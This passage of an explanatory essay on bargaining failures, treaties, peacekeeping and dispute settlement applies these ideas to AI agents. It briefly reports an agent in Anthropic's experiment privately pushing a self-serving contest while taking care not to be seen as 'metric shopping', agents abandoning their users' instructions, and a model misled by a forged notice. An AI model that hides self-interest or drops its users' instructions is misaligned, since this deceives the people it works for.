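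The experiment tests rival instructions and involves neither a shortage nor two governments. Another test in the same research did involve a shortage. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, had no other way to coordinate, and flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Like the crowding that Johnson studied, this was a failure to coordinate rather than a fight.

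### Disagreeing about what is fair

Two sides can fail to agree even if they know everything about each other, can keep their promises and both want to cooperate. Suppose two equally strong councils dispute a lake worth 1, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 0.35 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 0.35.

The northern council represents twelve boats and the southern one eight. The northerners think a fair split gives every boat the same amount, so they claim 0.6 of the total. The southerners think a fair split treats the two councils equally, so they claim 0.5. Either split would be better for both than a fight. But the claims add up to 1.1, so if each council refuses to take less than it considers fair, they fight.

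Neither council is bluffing, and they can end up fighting even if neither is foolish. If the northerners knew that the southerners would accept any share above 0.35, they could offer them 0.36. Refusing unfair offers protects a council from this kind of exploitation, but it leads to disaster when the other side has a different idea of fairness and is just as firm.

This complicates Fearon's argument that war is easier to avoid when both sides would lose more by fighting. Greater losses mean that both sides prefer more of the possible splits to war, but also that someone could call more of those splits fair. If each council lost only 0.05 by fighting, the southerners could expect 0.45 from a fight, and the northerners would know that they could not get 0.6 without one. The northerners might still insist on 0.6, but they could no longer tell themselves that the southerners would be better off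 accepting.

Each council's idea of fairness also gives it the larger of the two shares on offer, which is suspicious. Something similar happened in several of Anthropic's runs with Mythos 5. The agents agreed to settle their dispute with a contest in which each would build its version of the program and the one that performed best would stay. In one run, the Rust agent noted privately that Rust would probably win such a contest. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

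Performance is a reasonable test, but so is how easily the owner's staff could maintain the program, and that test might have favoured a different language. The other two agents accepted the contest, lost it and handed over the program, although this meant abandoning their users' instructions. They kept their promise when nothing forced them to, so at least in this setting the commitment problem didn't arise. But the agents never had to choose between competing tests, so we don't know whether they would have settled if the TypeScript agent had insisted on a test that TypeScript would win.

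## Settling rival claims without force

Rival councils can fail to settle for several reasons, and a remedy for one problem may do little for another. A limit that both councils can keep in a good year may ruin one of them in a drought. A promise that is easy to keep may still be worthless because the council that made it will later gain by breaking it. Neighbours may also fight over a boundary because they know no other way to settle it.

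### Terms for a dry year

Suppose a river carries 100 units of water a year past two farming districts. The northern council, upstream, promises to let 40 units through each year. Its farmers need at least 35 units to save their crops, and the southern farmers need 20. Then a drought cuts the river to 60 units. The northern council will probably break its promise, because keeping it would leave the northern farmers only 20 units and ruin their harvest, while the southern farmers would get twice what they need.

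If the treaty had promised the southerners 40% of the river instead of 40 units, they would get 24 units, the northerners would keep 36, and both harvests would survive. But even a percentage share would fail if the river fell to 50 units, which can't meet both districts' needs however they divide it.

In 1999, a drought left Israel less able to deliver the water it owed Jordan under their 1994 peace treaty. Tir and Stinnett (2012) mention this case in *Weathering climate change*, a study of countries that had signed 315 river agreements since 1950. They gave each agreement one point for each of four features it included: joint monitoring, a procedure for disputes, a means of enforcement, and an international body to run the agreement. Then they counted how often the signatories threatened or used force against each other.

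Such clashes were about 40% more likely where water was very scarce than where it was plentiful. Tir and Stinnett estimate that a treaty with all four features made clashes 71% less likely than a treaty with none. That figure looks too high. The coefficient they publish for the same model implies a fall of at most 50%, and their other model gives a fall of 37% where water is plentiful and 56% where it is very scarce. They take the gap between 37% and 56% as a sign that institutions help most where countries need them most, but the coefficient that tests this is smaller than its standard error, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

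Friendly countries may also find it easier to sign detailed treaties. Tir and Stinnett reply that countries tend to add these features when conditions are difficult, which would make the treaties look less effective than they are. Their evidence is also weaker because they counted clashes whether or not they were about water. Only 7% of the treaties had any means of enforcement, so whatever good the treaties did probably came mostly from monitoring, talking and shared administration.

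Monitoring matters more under a proportional share than a fixed one. The southerners can check for themselves whether 40 units arrived, but they need to know how much water entered the river upstream to check whether they got 40%. A northern council that kept the only gauge could understate the flow, as Borah's AI kings understated their pool.

### Paying to break a rule

A council may also want permission to break a rule in an emergency. Trade agreements usually allow this through an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a game-theoretic model to show why a country must give something up to use the clause.

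Suppose two councils agree on catch limits, and the agreement's future is worth 5 to each. A council would gain 1 by exceeding its limit in an ordinary season and 6 in a terrible one. Without an escape clause, the agreement ends in the first terrible season, because 6 is more than 5. The table shows what happens if a council can exceed its limit once by paying a fee. For simplicity, the agreement's future stays worth 5 whatever the fee.

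| Fee | Ordinary season | Terrible season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | pays and exceeds the limit | pays and exceeds the limit |
| 3 | keeps to the limit | pays, exceeds the limit and returns next season |
| 5.5 | keeps to the limit | ends the agreement |

Any fee between 1 and 5 keeps councils in the agreement and holds them to the limit in ordinary seasons. If the fee were 0.5, councils would exceed the limit even in ordinary seasons. If it were 5.5, a council in trouble would gain 0.5 from using the clause and keep a future worth 5, for a total of 5.5, which is less than the 6 it would get by leaving the agreement.

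The council pays to stay in the agreement, so nobody has to force it to, but somebody does have to confirm to the others that it paid. Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause can make an agreement easier to reach. Each side has reason to hold out for better terms if they are permanent, but has less at stake if it can occasionally escape them.

Their evidence from trade is suggestive. A country that used the main escape clause in the postwar trade rules had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equal retaliation. Anti-dumping duties, which a government imposes after accusing foreign firms of selling too cheaply, usually cost less to use. The United States opened 92 cases under its version of the main clause between 1975 and 1990, about six a year, and American industries filed 77 anti-dumping petitions between 1994 and 1999, about thirteen a year. This fits the prediction that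 countries use escapes more often when they cost less, but the two counts cover different periods and different kinds of complaint.

The model assumes that trouble hits each side independently. Rosendorff and Milner say that shared trouble wouldn't change their main result, which is plausible for tariffs. In a drought, however, both councils on a lake might pay the fee in the same season, and their payments wouldn't restore the fish. An escape clause suits a misfortune that hits one side, such as a storm that wrecks the northern harbour. A proportional share, or a reserve like the one Rehm gave some of the AI fishers, is better for a shortage that hits both.

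### Outside guarantees

Flexible terms don't help when one side expects to be strong enough next year to ignore them. In the earlier example of a growing rival, both councils preferred the deal to a fight, but it failed because the breakaway council had promised to accept 0.4 of the lake the next season, when it could expect to get 0.55 by fighting.

Suppose a larger council from a nearby lake offers to punish whoever breaks the deal, so that the offender would lose 0.3. The breakaway council would gain 0.15 by breaking the deal, so it will comply if it thinks the chance of punishment is above a half. The guarantor's promise therefore has to be believable too, and a guarantor with domestic problems may not carry out the punishment.

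Peacekeepers are the best-studied guarantors. Many are lightly armed, and under the traditional rules they may use force only in self-defence, so they can't overpower an army. But they can watch a ceasefire line and report who crossed it, which makes a surprise attack harder and an accident less likely to restart a war. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviewed the statistical research and concluded that peacekeeping works, and that the remaining questions are how, when and why.

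The Conversation's *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think* reports that the United Nations has completed complex missions in 16 conflicts since the Cold War. Eleven of those missions carried out their mandates and left, and none of those 11 countries has gone back to civil war. The count somewhat overstates the success of UN missions because it excludes those that can't leave while fighting continues. It also doesn't compare these countries with similar ones that had no peacekeepers.

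In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) used simulations to estimate how different peacekeeping policies would have affected armed conflict from 2001 to 2013. They based the simulations on estimates of how past missions had affected the outbreak, escalation, length and return of wars. They calculated that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two-thirds less major armed conflict than with no missions. This estimate assumes that the large hypothetical missions would have worked as well as the missions that were actually sent.

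The UN also chooses where to send its troops. If it picked easy cases, peacekeepers would get credit for peace that would have lasted anyway, and if it picked the hardest, they would look less useful than they are. Fortna suggests that earlier researchers probably disagreed about peacekeeping because some studied all civil wars and others only those that ended in a negotiated settlement, or because they measured different outcomes.

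The political scientist Séverine Autesserre makes a different complaint, that the UN concentrates on elections and deals between national leaders while local quarrels continue to cause violence. Dorn and Collins (2020) answer such critics in *Peacekeeping works*, arguing that even missions that fail in some respects save lives and help the peace process. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the UN is right to give national leaders priority over local quarrels.

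### A share of power, and autonomy that comes too late

Guarantors eventually leave, so a more lasting remedy is to give each side enough power to protect itself, through seats in the government, posts in the army or control of its own region. In 2003, the political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that had ended in negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that the more kinds of power-sharing an agreement included (political, territorial, military or economic), the more likely peace was to last.

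Enemies who are ready for peace may also be readier to share power, so the agreements may be only part of the reason peace lasts. Signing an agreement is also easier than carrying it out. In 2008, Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson examined whether parties had kept their promises and found that peace lasted longer where they had carried out military and territorial terms. Carrying out political terms made no clear difference, perhaps because a government gives up less by granting a cabinet seat than by merging armies.

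The effect of territorial autonomy, in which a group runs its own region, depends on when it is granted. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) tracks ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2009, a period with 136 outbreaks of separatist conflict. The table shows how far each concession lowered the odds of an outbreak, compared with groups that had neither autonomy nor a share of central power. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients in the paper's main comparison.

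| Concession | No earlier conflict | After an earlier conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy without central power | 76% lower | 28% lower |
| Share in central government | 86% lower | 79% lower |

The 28% could easily be due to chance, which doesn't prove that late autonomy is useless. But the difference between 76% and 28% is hard to attribute to chance. Cederman and colleagues therefore conclude that autonomy alone may be "too little, too late" once a group has fought the state.

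Autonomy may not end a separatist conflict once fighting has begun. Fighting tends to split a movement, and hardliners may reject terms that moderates accept. In the southern Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front signed an autonomy agreement in 1996, but the Moro Islamic Liberation Front rejected it and fought on. A regional government may also give separatists offices and money that they can use in another war.

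A central government can also take back the autonomy it has granted. Groups that had lost their autonomy in the previous two years had about six times the odds of rebelling. A group with ministers in the central government is better placed to block the loss of its autonomy. After the Biafran War, for example, Nigeria's government gave the defeated Igbo an amnesty and took them back into the civil service, and more than forty years later war had not returned along the same lines.

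Governments may grant autonomy to the groups they expect to rebel, which makes autonomy look less effective at preventing conflict than it is. They may also shut out the groups they fear most, which makes inclusion look more effective than it is. Cederman and colleagues tried to correct for this using colonial history. British rulers often governed through local leaders and French rulers seldom did, so large groups in former British colonies were more likely to end up with autonomy. Using this difference, the researchers found that the simpler analysis tends to underestimate how much autonomy reduces conflict. The method works only if British rule had no other effect on later conflict between large groups and the state. But British rule also left many chiefs with more power, and they could have encouraged or restrained rebellion whether or not their region was autonomous.

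When a region gains autonomy, fighting with the central government may give way to fighting between groups within the region. *Territorial autonomy and the tradeoff between civil and communal violence* examines this risk and stresses the need for an inclusive central government alongside autonomy. According to Juon (2023), in *The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?*, autonomous groups are more likely to mobilise while a country's whole political system is changing, and violence then becomes more likely if the government doesn't make concessions.

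### Ordinary quarrels in Liberia

Most disputes don't involve armies or ministers. In rural Liberia after the civil war, people often fought over land, and the courts were too weak to help much. In 2014, Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair published a trial of a campaign that taught people there to negotiate and mediate. The training went to 86 of 246 towns, picked at random, so the results can't be explained by calmer towns choosing the training. Similar self-selection could explain the results of the studies of peacekeeping and power-sharing.

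The training reached about 15% of adults in those towns. A year later, the trained towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others, and residents who hadn't attended benefited too. But there were some signs of more non-violent disagreements, and the trained towns had more extrajudicial punishment, in which residents punish suspected offenders without a court. A town that gets better at settling its own affairs may also become more willing to punish people itself.

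The three researchers returned after three years and found that violent disputes were still much less common in the trained towns. But residents with political connections felt more secure in their property, while those without them felt less secure. One possible reason is that mediators favour well-connected neighbours, whose goodwill they may need later. The results rely on residents' own reports, and trained residents may have known which answers the trainers hoped for. The towns were also all in one country, so the trial tested ways to settle disputes between neighbours, not between governments.

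### Promises that another program can check

Unlike two councils, two programs can sometimes see how the other makes decisions by reading its instructions. Take the skippers' game from earlier, in which each earns 3 if both keep to the catch limit, 1 if both ignore it, and 5 by cheating while the other complies. If they meet only once, both cheat. Suppose instead that each sends a program to play for her, and each program can read the other before it acts. One skipper's program keeps to the limit if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise ignores the limit.

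If the other skipper submits the same program, both earn 3. If she submits anything else, the first program ignores the limit, and she can earn at most 1. So neither gains by changing her program, even though they will never meet again and nobody enforces anything. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result in 2004.

The rule fails if the two programs differ by even a comma. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed that differently written programs can also cooperate, if each looks for a mathematical proof that the other will. Neither method works directly for agents built on large language models. Nobody can yet prove what such a model will do by examining the billions of numbers inside it, and an owner could show the other side one model and then run another.

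A more practical approach is to put the promise in a small program outside the model. Two owners could each lock up a deposit, and the program would pay an owner's deposit to the other if that owner's agent caught more than 5 units of fish. The program is short enough for both sides to read, and it works the same way whatever either model intends. But somebody still has to weigh the fish, and the program can't check whether that person reports the weight accurately.

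### Making a clash less costly

Some disputes will still end badly, but the owners may be able to agree on a less harmful way to clash. Suppose two programs bargain over a cove, one for a northern owner and one for a southern owner. Each can insist or give way, and if both insist, they cut each other's nets. The first number in each pair is what the northern owner gets.

| | South insists | South gives way |
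|---|---|---|
| North insists | −5, −5 | 3, 1 |
| North gives way | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If each program insists one time in seven, neither can do better by changing how often it insists. They clash in one dispute out of 49, and each owner gets 1.86 on average.

Now suppose the owners agree that if both programs insist, they will close the cove for a season instead of cutting nets, which loses each owner only 1. If they simply tell their programs this, insisting becomes less dangerous, and by the same reasoning each program insists one time in three. The milder penalty therefore makes clashes more than five times as common and lowers each owner's average to 1.67.

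In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a way round this, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. In the cove example, both owners instruct their programs to close the cove if both insist, but to choose as though they would cut nets instead. The programs insist as rarely as before, but a clash does less harm, so each owner's average rises to 1.94. The owners don't need to know how often their programs will insist. As long as the programs play the changed game as they would have played the original, every outcome is at least as good for both owners as it would have been in the original.

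Each owner has a reason to cheat on this arrangement. If the northern owner secretly tells her program how bad a clash would really be, the program will always insist, because the southern program still gives way six times out of seven. She then gets 2.43 on average and the southern owner gets 0.71. The owners therefore must be able to inspect each other's instructions and know that the programs they inspected are the ones that will play.

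### Arbitration

In the last section, two claimants to a throne both preferred a coin toss to a war, but the loser would have fought anyway, because a war was still worth 0.45 to him. If each claimant first deposits something worth 0.5 with a third party, and forfeits it by rejecting the result, the loser does better to accept. An arbitrator works in much the same way. She decides who gets what, and the deposit gives the loser a reason to obey.

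For AI agents, this is easy to write into software. A buyer's agent pays for a catch in advance, a program holds the money, and the seller's agent sends the fish. If the buyer complains before a deadline, an arbitrator looks at the evidence and the program pays whoever wins. People already use systems like this. Kleros, a blockchain service that began in 2018, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and a program can carry out their verdict automatically. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, users sign a record of what they authorised their agent to buy, which could help show whether the agent or the merchant was at fault.

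These services settle claims between people or companies under rules that both sides have accepted. The AI agents in Anthropic's experiment hadn't accepted any such rules, and some improvised by holding a contest or asking a human to decide. That is encouraging, but nobody compared groups that had an arbitrator with groups that didn't. The formal results on programs that read each other's code and on safe Pareto improvements are proofs about idealised players, so they don't show how LLM agents would behave.

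Using a language model as the sole arbitrator would be risky. In Rehm's fishery, a forged official notice led a model to approve removing a boat that didn't need to leave, and parties to a dispute have a strong incentive to try something similar. It would help to separate the evidence from the parties' arguments and to give them a right of appeal to a person.

### Agents that can be copied, inspected or reset

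A rule that gives each agent an equal share or vote fails if owners can copy their agents. Suppose two owners have one agent each, and the agents split a lake's catch equally. If one owner makes three copies of her agent, she has four of the five agents and can claim 80% of the fish. She could gain a majority in a shared council the same way. Shares and votes therefore have to be assigned to owners, or to something else that is hard to duplicate. Steem tied votes to tokens for a similar reason, but the exchanges could then vote with their customers' tokens.

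Reputation is also less useful, because a new copy starts with a clean record. A deposit is safer, and an escape fee still works if the owner pays it. Graduated penalties like those in Ostrom's design principles need a record of earlier offences that is tied to the owner.

Agents can be reset, which creates a problem that human negotiators seldom face. Suppose the northern owner obtains a copy of the southern agent. She can make it one offer after another until she finds the smallest share it will accept, resetting it after each one so that it never learns she is probing. Then she offers the real agent only that share. The southern owner can prevent this by keeping the agent's instructions secret, but then the northern owner can't check the agent's promises. It may be better to publish the promises and hide only the lowest offer the agent will accept.

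Resetting an agent also makes it forget what it agreed to, so the agreement has to be kept in a record that neither owner can change alone. Proportional shares are easier to apply to AI agents than most remedies, because they depend on a measurement rather than on anyone's memory or goodwill.

For agents on one platform, the obvious guarantor is the platform, which can hold deposits and cut off an agent that ignores a ruling. But platforms often have their own agents, so they would be judging their competitors. When the parties are companies, a court can hold them to their contract, unless their governments won't enforce each other's judgments. In that case, or when the parties are governments, the agreement is like a peace treaty, and needs either a stronger third party to enforce it or terms that each side will keep out of self-interest.

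### Settlements that reward the wrong side

A peaceful settlement can still be unjust. If rebels win cabinet posts by fighting, people who stayed peaceful may conclude that they should have fought too. Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler argued in 2005 that power-sharing deals in Africa had encouraged further insurgencies in this way. The usual reply is that refusing to negotiate prolongs the war, and that a government can avoid rewarding violence by making its offer before anyone takes up arms. Cederman and colleagues' results support early offers, though they compared groups that received concessions with groups that didn't, and did not examine what lessons other groups drew.

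A policy for answering excessive demands can also remove the incentive to make them. In the last section's dispute about fairness, the northern council claimed 0.6 of the lake, the southern council thought 0.5 fair, and each could expect 0.35 from a fight. The southern council could announce that it will accept 0.4 with probability 0.59 and otherwise fight. By claiming 0.6, the northern council could then expect 0.59 × 0.6 + 0.41 × 0.35, or just under 0.5, which is slightly less than it would get by asking for half.

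Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, suggested the principle in 2013 that a party should accept an unfair bargain only on terms that leave the other side with less than a fair bargain would. If the northerners sincerely believe that 0.6 is fair and refuse to change their demand, the two sides still settle more often than they fight. But the southerners must be able to commit to the policy, because once they receive the demand, giving in is always better for them than fighting.

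The objection about entrenching an unjust system is harder to answer. A safe Pareto improvement starts from the existing balance of power. If the southern owner is weak because somebody once stole half her boats, the improvement saves her nets but leaves her weak. A guarantor who keeps the peace between a council and its own members can also entrench an unjust system. In the earlier example of the unpopular levy, the skippers won a vote on future levies only because they could threaten a revolt in a bad season. If an outside power had guaranteed order on the lake, the council could have kept the levy and given them nothing.

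One reply is that the skippers might have lost the revolt, and that many people who suffer in a war have no say in starting it. These are good reasons to prefer a settlement, but they don't justify every settlement. A guarantor could make its protection conditional on the council holding the vote, and the parties could agree to reopen the terms after a fixed number of years. The Liberian trial suggests another check, which is to ask the people with the fewest connections whether they feel safer than before.
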